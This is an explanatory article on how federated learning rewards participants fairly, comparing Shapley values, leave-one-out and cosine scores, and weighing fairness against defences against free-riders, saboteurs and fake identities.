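# Fair rewards for participants in federated learning, and the conflict with protection against dishonest ones

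## What is federated learning, and why reward its participants?

Federated learning is a method of training one machine-learning model on data that many parties hold, while the data stay with their owners. Each party, or participant, trains the model on its own records and sends only the resulting change in the model to a central computer, the server, which combines the changes. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) introduced the method at Google for mobile phones, in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. Hospitals, banks and drug companies have since tried it on records that they cannot or will not hand over. Researchers have studied how to reward participants for what they contribute, and whether a scheme that rewards them fairly can also withstand participants who cheat.

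### One training round

Training proceeds in rounds. The server picks some or all of the participants and sends them the current model's parameters, a long list of numbers. Each participant adjusts the parameters on its own data by stochastic gradient descent: it takes a small batch of examples, works out which way to shift each parameter to reduce the error, makes a small shift, and repeats with the next batch. After one or more passes through its data, the participant returns the adjusted model or, equivalently, the difference from the model it received, called its update. The server averages the participants' results to produce the starting model for the next round. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) reports that a model trained on phones typically needs 500 to 10,000 rounds.

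The averaging rule of McMahan and colleagues, Federated Averaging or FedAvg, counts each participant in proportion to the size of its dataset:

w_new = (n₁/n)·w₁ + (n₂/n)·w₂ + … + (n_K/n)·w_K

Here w₁ is the model participant 1 returns, n₁ is the number of training examples participant 1 has, K is the number of participants, and n is the total number of examples. Suppose three hospitals train a model together, and one of its parameters is 2.0 when the round begins.

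| Hospital | Records | Weight | Value returned | Update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6,000 | 0.6 | 2.4 | +0.4 |
| B | 3,000 | 0.3 | 2.1 | +0.1 |
| C | 1,000 | 0.1 | 1.0 | −1.0 |

The new value is 0.6 × 2.4 + 0.3 × 2.1 + 0.1 × 1.0 = 2.17. *Federated Learning for Generalization, Robustness, Fairness*, a survey by Huang, Ye and colleagues (2023), notes that some systems give every participant the same weight instead. With equal weights the result would be about 1.83, so the parameter would decrease, whereas FedAvg increases it. The choice of weights therefore determines how much each participant's data influences the model, even without a reward scheme.

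Averaging the parameters of separately trained networks does not necessarily give a usable network. McMahan and colleagues tested this with pairs of models that recognise handwritten digits, each trained on its own 600 examples. When the two models started from different random parameters, their average performed badly. When they started from the same parameters, the average had a clearly lower error on the full training set than either model alone. This is why the server begins every round by sending out a common model.

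Keeping data with the participants does not by itself make it private, because model updates can reveal information about the records used to compute them. *FedIncome* (2026), a study of income estimation for digital lenders, therefore treats federated learning as a way to organize training, not as a formal privacy guarantee. Cryptographic methods can limit the server to seeing only the sum of all updates, but this hides the individual updates that most reward schemes need.

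### Phones, hospitals and uneven data

The term "federated learning" covers two quite different settings. In the "cross-device" setting, the participants are phones or sensors. Avent and colleagues list up to ten billion of them, with about 50 to 5,000 taking part in any one round. Each device will probably train only once for a given task, and the server cannot address it individually. In the "cross-silo" setting, the participants are organisations, typically between 2 and 100, which the server can identify and which take part repeatedly. A scheme that records each participant's past conduct needs stable identities, so it suits organisations much better than phones.

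The institutional groups can be very small. *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* (Malkani, 2026) points out that each group in FLamby, a collection of real medical datasets for testing federated learning, has between two and six institutions. Thirteen banks took part in the payment-messaging network Swift's trial of fraud detection on ten million synthetic transactions, according to Payment Expert's *Swift pilots AI fraud shield as banks look for united defence* (2025). Five drug companies needed less than ten weeks to refine OpenFold3, a model that predicts protein structure, on their confidential data, according to Apheris' *A new operational standard for industrial federation*. Apheris, which ran the project, reports that the training data contained 20,167 private structures and that, on 1,056 structures held back for testing, the share of cases in which the model correctly placed a drug-like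 molecule against its protein rose from 28.9% to 46.8%. Gains of that size explain why competitors might agree to train a model together.

Participants rarely have similar data. Researchers call such data non-IID or heterogeneous, or, in plain terms, uneven. The most visible difference is in amount. In a set of skin images from six centres that Malkani used, the largest centre has 9,930 training images, or 53.4% of the total, and the smallest has 351, or 1.9%. The mix of cases can also differ, because hospitals specialise in different diseases. The same thing can look different from place to place, as parked cars do where it snows. The same input can also have different right answers, since the most likely next word in a message depends on who is typing and where. Each participant's training pulls the shared model towards its own data, so updates differ even when everyone is honest. Hospital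 C's −1.0 in the example might simply reflect a different group of patients.

### The large bank's objection

In its basic form, federated learning gives every participant the same final model regardless of what each contributed, so those with the best data have the most to lose. *Incentive-Based Federated Learning* (Hewa Kaluannakkage and Buyya, 2025) describes how participants pay for computing and communication and accept some risk to their data, while the benefit arrives late and goes to everyone.

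The standard example comes from banking. Several banks want a model that predicts whether small and medium-sized firms will repay their loans. The largest bank has the most customers and the best data. If it trains honestly, its smaller rivals receive a model that gets much of its quality from the large bank's records, and they may use it to take that bank's customers. *Towards Fair and Privacy-Preserving Federated Deep Models* (2019) used this example. Lyu, Xu and Wang (2020), in *Collaborative Fairness in Federated Learning*, argue from it that equal treatment can keep strong participants away. Neither paper reports a bank that refused to take part.

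Better evidence comes from *Research in Collaborative Learning Does Not Serve Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Practice* (Kuo, Yadav and Smith, 2025), which interviewed 21 people who work on federated projects between organisations. Interviewees worried that those with the least or poorest data often gain the most from a shared model, and federations tended to form among organisations of similar size. This supports the premise of the bank example, but it does not show that anyone wants the remedy researchers offer. The projects relied on legal contracts, asked members for roughly equal contributions and gave all of them the final model. Only one interviewee described a real case of estimating contributions, which academic researchers did on a system separate from the members' network.

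The contracts work partly because the groups leave out unequal partners, so their success doesn't show that scoring is unnecessary. Kuo and colleagues call the equal-contribution rule simple but restrictive. A small clinic with rare cases and a large teaching hospital would have trouble meeting it. Reward schemes are meant to make such partnerships possible. Since practitioners hardly use them, most of what is known about how they behave comes from simulations.

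Participants can be rewarded with money, with tokens that stand in for money, or with a better copy of the model. In an example from Hewa Kaluannakkage and Buyya, a program on a blockchain (a ledger that the participants share) divides 100 tokens among those whose updates raised the model's accuracy by at least 2%. In the scheme of Lyu and colleagues, the server instead passes on more of the combined update to participants with a higher standing, so strong contributors end up with more accurate models than weak ones. Rewarding participants with better models needs no budget, which helps when nobody yet knows what the model will earn. *Fairness in Federated Learning* (2025), a critical review, found that almost a third of the papers it examined reward participants by contribution. It objects that a hospital with a poor model passes the harm on to its patients.

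Either form requires a contribution score, a number meant to measure how much one participant improved the shared model. The best-known candidate is the Shapley value, which averages what a participant adds to the group over every order in which its members could have joined.

### Four kinds of misconduct

Dishonest participants want different things, and a defence against one aim may do nothing about another.

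A free-rider is a participant who tries to get the reward without doing the work. *Free-riders in Federated Learning* (Lin, Du and Liu, 2019) first described the attack: if updates bring payment or access to the model, a participant with no data has a reason to invent them. Free-riders may also have data but want to avoid the computation or the privacy risk. The crudest method is to send back the model just received. If Hospital C did this, it would return 2.0, the average would be 2.27, and training would continue. Slightly more careful free-riders add a little noise, or submit the difference between the last two shared models as their own update.

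A saboteur wants to damage the model. Huang and colleagues distinguish Byzantine attacks, which lower the model's performance in general, from backdoor attacks, which make it give a wrong answer chosen by the attacker when a certain trigger appears in the input. Backdoor attacks leave ordinary performance intact. Saboteurs can falsify the update directly or corrupt the data used to compute it, for instance by labelling pictures of the digit 1 as 7 before training.

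The third kind of misconduct is running false identities, which papers call Sybils. A group of hospitals that receives ten updates cannot tell whether they come from ten hospitals or from one party with ten accounts, as *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records* (Tertulino, Almeida and Alencar, 2026) points out. If the server weights all accounts equally and hospital C opens two more, C controls three of the five accounts, or 60% of the average. If the server also pays every account the same, C collects 60% of the money. Weighting by data size does not prevent this kind of cheating, because the server normally relies on the size each participant reports. *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* (2018) notes that a participant can inflate this figure by copying its dataset. If hospital C declared 10,000 records instead of 1,000, its weight would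 rise from 10% to about 53%, and the parameter would fall to 1.62.

Finally, a participant may try to distort the contribution scores while leaving the model largely unharmed. Pejo, Biczok and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning*, built two such attacks, one that raises the attacker's own score and one that lowers a chosen rival's. Participants have a motive to do this only because the scores have consequences. Like a free-rider, such an attacker still wants a good final model, so a defence based on detecting falling accuracy may miss both.

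### Weight, reputation and reward

Papers on fair rewards often use one number for several purposes. A participant's averaging weight determines how far its update moves the model in a round. Its reputation is a running record of how the server has rated its past updates. Its reward share is the part of the payment, or the quality of model, that it receives.

These could easily differ for hospital C. Its averaging weight under FedAvg is 0.1, because it holds a tenth of the records. If C is the only one of the three that treats a certain disease, the model may be useless for that disease without it, and a fair reward might be well above a tenth. Yet C's updates differ from those of A and B, so a reputation based on agreement would be low. *Robust Reputation-Driven Crowdsourced Federated Learning* (2026) proposes such a reputation, which grows when a participant's updates pass a filter for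 consistency with the rest and does not depend on performance. It may help to keep attackers out, but it cannot serve as a contribution score. Reputation also takes time to build, so a newly admitted hospital has none, however good its data.

Hewa Kaluannakkage and Buyya's design has separate layers for scoring contributions, turning scores into rewards, paying them out and tracking reputation. *A Reputation Mechanism Is All You Need* (Xu and Lyu, 2021) combines these functions. The server compares the direction of each participant's update with that of the combined update and smooths the result over the rounds. The resulting reputation sets the participant's weight in the next average and how much of the combined update it may download. A participant whose reputation drops below a threshold is permanently removed from the group. An honest hospital C could therefore lose influence, reward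 and membership for the same reason. Other schemes scale a participant's influence or pay by a reliability weight, often derived from reputation, which raises the same question about what the weight measures.

The underlying difficulty is that the server receives updates but never the data that produced them. If hospital C returns 1.0 while A and B return more than 2, the updates alone don't show whether C has different patients, has mislabelled some records, or is trying to spoil the model. Robust aggregation, which uses averaging rules that limit the effect of outlying updates, protects the model from attackers but can also discount an honest hospital with unusual patients. On real hospital data, Malkani found that several such rules gave the least influence to whichever hospital sent the most atypical updates, even with no attacker present. The server could instead test each update on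 trustworthy data of its own, but the test is only as good as those data, which would have to include patients like C's. Tertulino and colleagues remark that, in medicine, hospitals use federated learning to avoid gathering representative patient data on the server.

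## What counts as a fair reward?

Even if the server could see every participant's data and measure every contribution exactly, it would still have to decide what to reward. *Proportional Fairness in Federated Learning* (Zhang, Malekmohammadi and colleagues, 2022) observes that the field has no unified definition of fairness. It compares this disagreement to one in social choice theory, where utilitarians want the greatest total benefit, egalitarians want the worst-off to receive enough, and the two aims can conflict. Proposals for dividing rewards differ similarly. Some give everyone the same reward, some base rewards on contribution, some compensate participants for costs and delay, and some make allowances for participants with few resources.

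What participants consider fair probably depends on their position in the federation. Xu, Nanda and Liang (2023), in *Designing Incentive Mechanisms for Fair Participation in Federated Learning*, distinguish "dominant" participants, which have ample resources and want benefits to match contributions, from "vulnerable" ones, which want a model that is equally useful to all. This account of their motives is plausible, but it is not based on a survey of participants.

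A small example helps to compare the principles. Participants A and B hold similar data, and C holds rare data. A value function, the rule that says how good a model trained by a given group is, assigns these values:

| Group that trains the model | Value |
|---|---|
| A | 10 |
| B | 10 |
| C | 4 |
| A and B | 12 |
| A and C | 16 |
| B and C | 16 |
| A, B and C | 20 |

Suppose each point is worth one unit of money, so that the three have 20 to divide.

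### Equal shares

Equal division gives each participant 6.67. Its advantages are largely practical. Nobody has to compute a score, so the server can leave individual updates encrypted and participants have no score to manipulate. Participants also know their share in advance. The federations that Kuo and colleagues studied reward their members equally, but this doesn't show which principle the members hold, because their contributions are also roughly equal and paying by contribution would give about the same rewards.

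Equal shares can also match merit more closely than rewards based on a poor measure of it. *Federated Inference* (2026) examined systems in which participants keep their own trained models and pool the predictions. It tested how well different reward rules matched merit, defined as each model's own accuracy. It compared equal shares with two rules that don't require known correct answers. One rewards models for confidence, and the other rewards them for agreeing with the pooled prediction. When the participants' data contained very different mixes of labels, both rules could match merit less well than equal shares did, though they did better in some other settings. The result supports equal shares as a fallback when no trustworthy score exists. However, this definition of merit would rank C last, no matter how useful its rare data were to the group.

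Under a milder form of equality, participants keep what they could each earn alone and split only the surplus equally. If two firms could earn 6 and 2 separately and 12 together, the surplus is 4, and they receive 8 and 4. Dividing the surplus in proportion to their separate earnings would give them 9 and 3. Neither version works for A, B and C, because their separate values add up to 24 and they have only 20 to share.

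One objection to equal rewards is that a participant with useless data receives as much as anyone else. In *Towards Fairness-Aware Federated Learning*, Shi, Yu and Leung (2021) argue that treating participants equally regardless of what they could contribute makes it harder to attract those with good data, and that the model then performs worse on new cases.

### Shares by contribution

Contribution fairness is the principle that larger contributions earn larger rewards. The arguments for it are desert, since those who improve the model have a claim on what it earns, and incentives, since the large bank may otherwise stay away. Shi and colleagues define it as pay proportional to contribution. Yu and colleagues, whose payment scheme appears below, require only that the two be positively related, which would allow a much flatter pay scale.

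The amount of data is the easiest measure, but often a bad one. *Toward a Sustainable Federated Learning Ecosystem* (Ni, Li and colleagues, 2026) simulates four organisations that train a shared detector of network attacks. Paying by volume gave the cloud provider 48.17% of the money and the online shop much less, although the shop's data alone produced a good model. Ni and colleagues object that this rule rewards redundant records and discourages participants with small collections of rare cases.

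There are several ways to measure results instead of records. One is to score each participant by the model it trains alone, which gives A, B and C scores of 10, 10 and 4. Another is the leave-one-out score, the loss in value when one participant is removed from the full group. Without A the value falls from 20 to 16, so A scores 4, as does B. Without C it falls to 12, so C scores 8. A and B get low scores because each can stand in for the other. If both left, the value would fall by 16, twice the sum of their scores.

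A further possibility is to pay participants what they add when they join. If A joins first, B second and C third, they receive 10, 2 and 8. If B joins before A, their payments swap, although their data are equally good. Shi and colleagues note that such a rule encourages early joining, but it also makes pay depend on an accident of timing. The Shapley value removes the accident by averaging over every possible order:

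φᵢ = (1/n!) · Σ [v(P ∪ {i}) − v(P)]

Here φᵢ is participant i's Shapley value, n is the number of participants, v is the value function and P is the group already present when i joins. The sum runs over all n! orders in which the participants can join, so with three participants there are six orders.

| Order of joining | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| A, C, B | 10 | 4 | 6 |
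| B, A, C | 2 | 10 | 8 |
| B, C, A | 4 | 10 | 6 |
| C, A, B | 12 | 4 | 4 |
| C, B, A | 4 | 12 | 4 |
| Average | 7 | 7 | 6 |

Only the Shapley values add up to 20. The last column below shows the other scores scaled to the same total, so that the rules can be compared as payments.

| Rule | Scores of A, B, C | Payments to A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | none needed | 6.67, 6.67, 6.67 |
| Training alone | 10, 10, 4 | 8.33, 8.33, 3.33 |
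| Leave-one-out | 4, 4, 8 | 5, 5, 10 |
| Shapley value | 7, 7, 6 | 7, 7, 6 |

C ranks first under leave-one-out and last under both the Shapley value and training alone. Its pay ranges from 3.33 to 10, although its data is the same in each case. All three scores are reasonable interpretations of "contribution".

### The four axioms

Many researchers prefer the Shapley value because it follows from a short list of requirements. Neyman (1989), in *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value*, uses these four:

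- Efficiency: the payments add up to the value that the full group produces.
- Symmetry: two participants that add the same amount to every group receive the same pay.
- Null player: a participant that adds nothing to any group receives nothing.
- Additivity: if the value function is the sum of two others, such as the earnings from two separate uses of the model, each participant's pay is the sum of what it would receive under each.

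The uniqueness theorem states that only the Shapley value satisfies all four. (Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value* lists three axioms, because Lloyd Shapley's own version of efficiency already implies that null players get nothing.) The example shows why the axioms leave no freedom. Its seven values break down into six simple components:

| Component | Amount | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
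| A's data | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| B's data | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| C's data | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Overlap of A and B | −8 | −4 | −4 | 0 |
| Extra from combining A and C | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Extra from combining B and C | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 20 | 7 | 7 | 6 |

The value of any group is the sum of the components whose members are all present, so A and B together are worth 10 + 10 − 8 = 12. Within each component, the null-player axiom gives nothing to participants outside it, while efficiency and symmetry require an equal split among its members. Additivity then requires adding up the columns. Every value function can be split into components this way, so the axioms fix the division in every case.

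Neyman showed that the result holds even if the axioms apply only to the game in question, the smaller games its subgroups could play, and the sums and differences of these games. A federation therefore does not need to accept the axioms for every conceivable joint project.

### What the theorem leaves open

Each of the other rules breaks at least one axiom. Unscaled leave-one-out scores and scores from training alone fail efficiency, since they total 16 and 24 in the example instead of 20. Scaling them to total 20 restores efficiency but breaks additivity. Equal division satisfies efficiency, symmetry and additivity but fails the null-player axiom. The theorem excludes equal shares only because it assumes that participants who add nothing should get nothing, which a defender of equal shares disputes.

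The Shapley value also follows if we keep efficiency and symmetry but replace the null-player and additivity axioms with the requirement that a participant's pay depend only on what it adds to each group. This version makes it easier to see that costs, effort and need don't affect pay because the premises exclude them. The theorem determines how to divide the money once people accept a value function and agree to pay for added value, but it doesn't justify either choice.

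The choice of value function can change who earns most. If A, B and C judged their model only on a disease that C alone treats, and A's and B's data didn't help with it, C would receive the whole reward. Pejo (2026), in *Beyond performance-wise Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning*, estimated participants' Shapley values for three properties of a model: its tolerance of noisy data, its resistance to inputs altered to mislead it, and demographic parity, which is whether its predictions treat population groups alike. No participant did best on all three, and the scores were largely independent of one another. The four axioms hold whichever measure is used.

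There may also be no agreed way to compute the value. Shapley scoring needs a verifiable measure of quality, often a public test set, and some tasks have no clear right answers to put in one (Witt, Toyoda and colleagues, 2026, *Knowledge-Free Correlated Agreement for Incentivizing Federated Learning*).

The axioms also don't require that participants be better off staying than leaving. Ni and colleagues' main requirement is that no participant or subgroup should be able to earn more by breaking away. The Shapley payments in the example fail this test, because A receives 7 but its own model is worth 10, and A and C together receive 13 but could make 16. Every other division fails too, because B alone and A and C as a pair could make a total of 26, while the full group has only 20. Game theorists say such a game has an empty core.

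Ni and colleagues therefore propose the least core, the division that minimizes the largest shortfall of any participant or subgroup. In the example, that minimum is 3, and only the division 7, 7 and 6 achieves it, which is the same division the Shapley value gives.

The two rules can also give different results. In another simulation by Ni and colleagues, three institutions hold different data about the same heart patients: a demographics unit has age and sex, a general clinic has six measurements, and a cardiology department has five. The model's value is measured by its recall, the share of true heart-disease cases it detects, which is 0.857 with all three institutions' data.

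| Institution | Recall alone | Shapley value | Least core |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographics unit | 0.500 | 0.179 | 0.143 |
| General clinic | 0.607 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| Cardiology department | 0.821 | 0.429 | 0.464 |

Ni and colleagues prefer the least core here because it gives more weight to the department that the group can least do without. But in their figures, each institution's least-core share equals the recall it achieves alone minus 0.357. This suggests that the cardiologists get a larger share simply because they would do well without the others. Rewards then follow bargaining power, which may keep a group together without being what its members deserve.

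How much the threat to leave matters depends on what else participants receive. The comparison of 7 with 10 assumes that A gets only the payment for staying. In most federations A also gets to use the shared model, which is better than its own, so it might stay for 7 or even for nothing, unless its rivals gain more from the model than A does.

### Costs and waiting

A participant that contributes little may still have spent a lot. Suppose preparing the data costs A and B 2 each, while C pays specialists 7 to label its rare cases. The Shapley payments leave A and B with a profit of 5 each and C with a loss of 1. If the group first repays everyone's costs, 11 in total, and divides the remaining 9 equally, A and B receive 5 each and C receives 10. The best argument for this method is that nobody should lose money by helping a group that gains from the help.

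Repayment can also make participants more willing to contribute. Procaccia, Shao and Shapira (2025), in *Incentives in Federated Learning with Heterogeneous Agents*, model participants that each want the shared model to reach a certain accuracy at the least cost to themselves. Everyone benefits from a sample that one participant pays for, so each has a reason to leave the expense to others. Without coordination, even the best stable outcome can cost arbitrarily more than cooperation would, and sometimes no stable outcome exists. They propose computing a nearly cheapest plan for how many samples each participant supplies, then paying each participant exactly what its samples cost. They prove that participants cannot gain by manipulating this rule, and that no other payment rule that depends only on contributions has the same property. In this model a contribution is a number of samples, so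 the rule does not determine who deserves a share of any profit.

Late payment also burdens participants. The money may come from the model's future earnings, in which case participants bear their expenses long before the federation can pay them. Yu and colleagues designed the FL Incentivizer (FLI) for this situation in *A Sustainable Incentive Scheme for Federated Learning* (2020). FLI tracks how long each participant has waited and its "regret", the gap between what it should have received by now and what it has received. Each time revenue arrives, FLI divides it to raise the participants' collective benefit while reducing inequality in their regret and waiting time. Participants that have contributed more good data and waited longer get more of the next payment.

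Suppose a clinic should have received 60 by now and has received 20, while a hospital should have received 90 and has received 80. Their regrets are 40 and 10. If another 30 arrives and is divided in proportion to their entitlements, the clinic gets 12 and the hospital 18. The clinic still has a regret of 28, and the hospital has none. A rule that aimed only to equalise regret would give the clinic all 30, leaving both with a regret of 10. FLI balances equalising regret against the collective benefit.

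Yu and colleagues use three fairness criteria. Contribution fairness governs how much a participant should receive in the end. Regret distribution fairness requires regret to differ as little as possible between participants, and expectation fairness requires it to fall evenly over time as the payments come in. Delay therefore mainly affects who gets paid sooner.

In a comparison with five other sharing schemes, FLI attracted good data owners and produced the highest expected revenue. This is a business reason to count delay, but it doesn't show whether the result is fair. *Federated Learning at the Forefront of Fairness* (2026), a survey, still lists regret-based incentives among the common techniques. Repaying costs requires knowing what they were, and Shi and colleagues warn that nobody can guarantee that participants report such information truthfully.

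### Participants with few resources

Some participants contribute little because they can't do more. Servers often choose the devices with the fastest connections or processors for each round, and no rule for dividing rewards helps a participant that is never chosen. Shi and colleagues describe how slower devices may never get a turn, earn nothing and leave, so the model misses the kinds of data that only they hold.

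The usual remedies give participants more chances to take part without changing how the money is divided. A server can guarantee that every participant is selected at some minimum rate, or give weak devices a smaller version of the model to train. According to Shi and colleagues, two studies of guaranteed selection found that it could improve the final model's accuracy, though it made training less efficient. An extension of the FMore auction scheme goes further, raising the chances of low-scoring bidders at the expense of high-scoring ones. These measures are compatible with paying by contribution because they give weak participants more opportunity to earn. They do less for a small clinic that contributes little because it has few patients.

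### An objection from outside the federation

All these principles concern the parties that train the model. *Fairness in Federated Learning*, by Taik, Chehbouni and Farnadi, argues that this leaves out the people the model affects, such as the patients of a hospital that receives a poor model. The scoring can also harm them, because it usually rewards data that raise overall performance. A clinic that serves a minority may rank low even if its records are essential for treating that minority well. If it then receives a smaller reward and drops out, the next model will serve its patients worse.

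Taik and colleagues also object to how the literature uses the word "fairness". They argue that penalties for free-riders belong under robustness, because such penalties protect the system from misuse. They note that researchers who study defences against attack often acknowledge that a filter may remove honest participants, and provide ways to correct the mistake. Papers on contribution fairness, however, tend to present a penalty for a low score as inherently just, even when the low score is caused by poor equipment or unusual data. One likely result, they write, is "the punishment of honest but nonconforming clients".

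The reply is that participation is voluntary. If a rule offers strong contributors too little, they may not take part, and the small clinic's patients would then have no shared model. Shi and colleagues and Ni and colleagues make similar arguments. The argument is sound, but it supports only as much inequality as is needed to keep people in the group. In the example, it would justify rewarding A more only if A would otherwise leave, whatever A's Shapley value. Taik and colleagues similarly question the need for extra incentives, since access to a better model may already be reason enough to take part.

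Neither side has much evidence from working federations. Taik and colleagues reviewed 121 papers and counted 26 on contribution-based rewards, about a fifth, although elsewhere they put the share at almost a third. Only one of the 26 reported experiments on data relevant to its stated use, so the claim that contribution-based pay keeps real groups together is largely untested. Taik and colleagues also infer most of the harms they describe from how the schemes work. They propose instead asking at each stage of a project who could be hurt and involving those people in the design. This may well lead to better decisions, but it provides no rule for dividing 20 among A, B and C.

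*Federated Agent Optimization* (2026), which concerns AI agents that share skills and memories as well as model updates, partly combines the two positions. It argues that a complete account of fairness must consider each participant's contributions, gains and burdens together, but it gives no formula for weighing them.

A federation with money to distribute can give every hospital the best available model and still pay them different amounts, which answers much of the objection about patients. A federation without money can reward strong contributors only by giving the others a worse model.

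## How is a participant's contribution measured?

Calculating the Shapley values of A, B and C required seven model values, one for each group that could train a model. N participants form 2^N − 1 such groups, so six hospitals form 63 and 20 form 1,048,575. An exact calculation requires training a separate model for each group, which is feasible only for the smallest federations. Researchers therefore use substitutes that need less computation. These differ in the data the server needs and in how many of the four axioms they satisfy.

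### Recombining stored updates

Training takes the most computation, and the server can avoid repeating it by storing every update from the real training run. It then averages the stored updates of a smaller group to estimate the model that group would have produced. In the earlier example, one parameter was 2.0, and hospitals A, B and C sent updates of +0.4, +0.1 and −1.0, based on 6,000, 3,000 and 1,000 records. For A and B, the average update is (6,000 × 0.4 + 3,000 × 0.1) / 9,000 = 0.3, so the parameter in their reconstructed model is 2.3. The same calculation gives 2.2 for A and C and about 1.83 for B and C. The server does this for every parameter and every group, tests each reconstructed model, and computes Shapley values from the results.

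Liu, Chen and colleagues explain in *GTG-Shapley* (2021) that the server can measure each participant's contribution once, after training ends, or measure it in every round and add up the scores. Either way, the server needs test data that represent the task well and each participant's updates.

The scores satisfy all four axioms for the reconstructed models, but these are not the models the groups would really have trained. After a few rounds, C's update starts from a shared model that A and B helped to build, so the model reconstructed for C alone includes some of their work. In *Ripple Shapley*, Zeng, Tian and colleagues also object that round-by-round scores ignore an early update's effect on every later round. Their method adds an estimate of these later effects to the immediate one. In their tests, 100 rounds of training with scoring took 985 seconds, compared with 481 for training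 alone and 61,438 for the slowest of three other Shapley-based methods. However, participants calculate and report how useful their own examples were, so the server has to trust figures that determine their rewards.

Recombining also leaves 2^N models to test. In *Reward Systems for Trustworthy Medical Federated Learning*, Pandl, Leiser and colleagues (2025) made each test very fast by having institutions train small classifiers on top of the shared network and combining the classifiers' outputs. Testing every combination of the six institutions, 63 in all, took 4.56 seconds. They estimate that 20 institutions would take about 21 hours, and that each additional institution would double the time.

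### GTG-Shapley's three shortcuts

Liu and colleagues timed round-by-round scoring with ten participants and found that testing the reconstructed models took about 98.5% of the time. Their method, GTG-Shapley ("guided truncation gradient"), therefore runs fewer tests.

It skips rounds in which the shared model barely improved and gives nobody credit for them. In the remaining rounds, it samples some of the possible joining orders and adds participants one at a time. Once the group's value is close to that of the full group, the server stops testing and gives zero to everyone still waiting to join. Both shortcuts break efficiency, because the scores no longer add up to the full value. In the order C, A, B from the earlier example, C and A together reach 16 of the 20 points, so a server that stopped there would give B nothing instead of 4.

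The remaining shortcut is to choose the sampled orders carefully. Suppose the server tests only the orders A, B, C and C, A, B. Participant A then averages 11 points, B gets 3 and C gets 6. A and B are interchangeable, but B scores lower because it never joins first, and early participants usually add the most. GTG-Shapley gives everyone an equal number of turns in the early places. With the three orders A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B, the scores become 8.67, 5.33 and 6, which are closer to the true values of 7, 7 and 6. A still scores over 60% more than B for equally good data, because symmetry holds only on average over many sampled orders.

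### Leave-one-out and cosine scores

The leave-one-out score takes much less computation. The server tests the full group's model and then, for each participant, a model that leaves that participant out, which makes 21 tests for 20 participants. It needs the same test data and individual updates as GTG-Shapley. The unscaled score satisfies the symmetry, additivity and null-player axioms but not the efficiency axiom, and it gives too little credit to participants with similar data, such as A and B.

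The cosine score needs no test data at all. It compares the direction of a participant's update with that of the average update:

score of i = (Δᵢ · Δ_avg) / (|Δᵢ| × |Δ_avg|)

Here Δᵢ is participant i's update, a list of numbers, and Δ_avg is the average of all the updates. The score is 1 if the two point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Suppose a model has two parameters, A and B both send the update (1, 0), and C sends (0, 1). The average is (0.67, 0.33), so A and B score 0.89 and C scores 0.45. C scores half as much because it is outnumbered, and the calculation does not measure which updates improved the model.

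This score is not guaranteed to satisfy any of the four axioms. A participant that adds nothing new can score highly by sending the same update as everyone else, and two equally useful participants can get different scores. The average also includes the participant's own update, which dishonest participants can exploit. Xu and Lyu's reputation scheme uses the same kind of comparison, so it has the same problems.

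### Estimators from 2026

Cheng, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding the Heroes*, try to keep the accuracy of Shapley values at the speed of a cosine score. Their hierarchical method has four steps:

1. The server compresses each update to about a thousand numbers, using a random projection that roughly preserves the distances between updates.
2. It sorts participants with similar updates into clusters. There are about √N of them, so 100 hospitals become 10 clusters.
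3. It treats each cluster as a single participant and estimates its Shapley value from 50 sampled orders, using trusted validation data.
4. It divides each cluster's score among the members according to how strongly their updates point in the direction that improves the model on the validation data. Members whose updates point the wrong way get nothing.

Cheng and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, with 16 participants, few enough to evaluate every group. They measured agreement with the exact scores by rank correlation, which is 1 when two sets of scores put the participants in the same order, 0 when the orders are unrelated and −1 when one order is the reverse of the other.

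| Method | Rank correlation with exact scores | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Exact Shapley value | 1 | 18,500 |
| Hierarchical method | 0.985 | 0.5 |
| GTG-Shapley | 0.81 | 12.4 |
| Cosine score | 0.355 | 0.55 |

They prove that the null-player axiom holds exactly, that symmetry holds exactly within a cluster and approximately between clusters, and that efficiency holds approximately. Additivity is lost because the last step uses an exponential formula to divide each cluster's score among its members. At the setting they used, a gap of 0.25 in alignment between two members gives one about 148 times the other's share. The server chooses this setting, so the ratio does not come from what the two members add to the model. A high rank correlation does little to show that payments are fair, because it compares only the order of participants, and payments depend on the size of each share.

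Kuznetsov and Wang (2026), in *Fairness-Aware Federated Learning with Trajectory Shapley Value*, change the value function instead. In each round the server trains the current model briefly on its own held-out data, 500 images in their experiment, and uses the resulting update as a reference. A group's value depends on how close its average update comes to it:

v(S) = 1 / (1 + d² / r²)

Here d is the distance between the group's update and the reference update, and r is the length of the reference update. A group whose update equals the reference has the value 1. An empty group, whose update is zero, has 0.5, and a group that moves equally far in the opposite direction has 0.2. The server estimates Shapley values from 20 sampled orders per round and adds them up over the rounds. It then replaces negative totals with zero, which breaks efficiency and additivity. More importantly, the value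 function measures resemblance to the server's small dataset, so a participant with cases missing from that dataset may get no credit for them.

Kuznetsov and Wang's experiment suggests that this happens. They used 100 participants: 50 with similar data, 30 with uneven data and 20 that trained on deliberately wrong labels. Their trajectory method gave zero weight to all 20 attackers, but also to many of the honest participants with uneven data. Leave-one-out gave substantial weight to most honest participants and small, mostly positive weights to the attackers. The cosine score did worst, giving almost nothing to many honest participants and its largest weight to an attacker. The trajectory method produced the most accurate model, so a server operator who wanted only the best model would choose it. If its weights also set pay, many honest participants would earn nothing.

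Both new methods still require trustworthy data on the server. Ukaye, Abdu-Aguye and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Free Contribution Estimation in Federated Learning using Gradient von Neumann Entropy*, avoid this by measuring how varied an update is. They look only at the network's final layer, where each class the model can predict has its own direction, and calculate

S = −Σ pⱼ ln pⱼ

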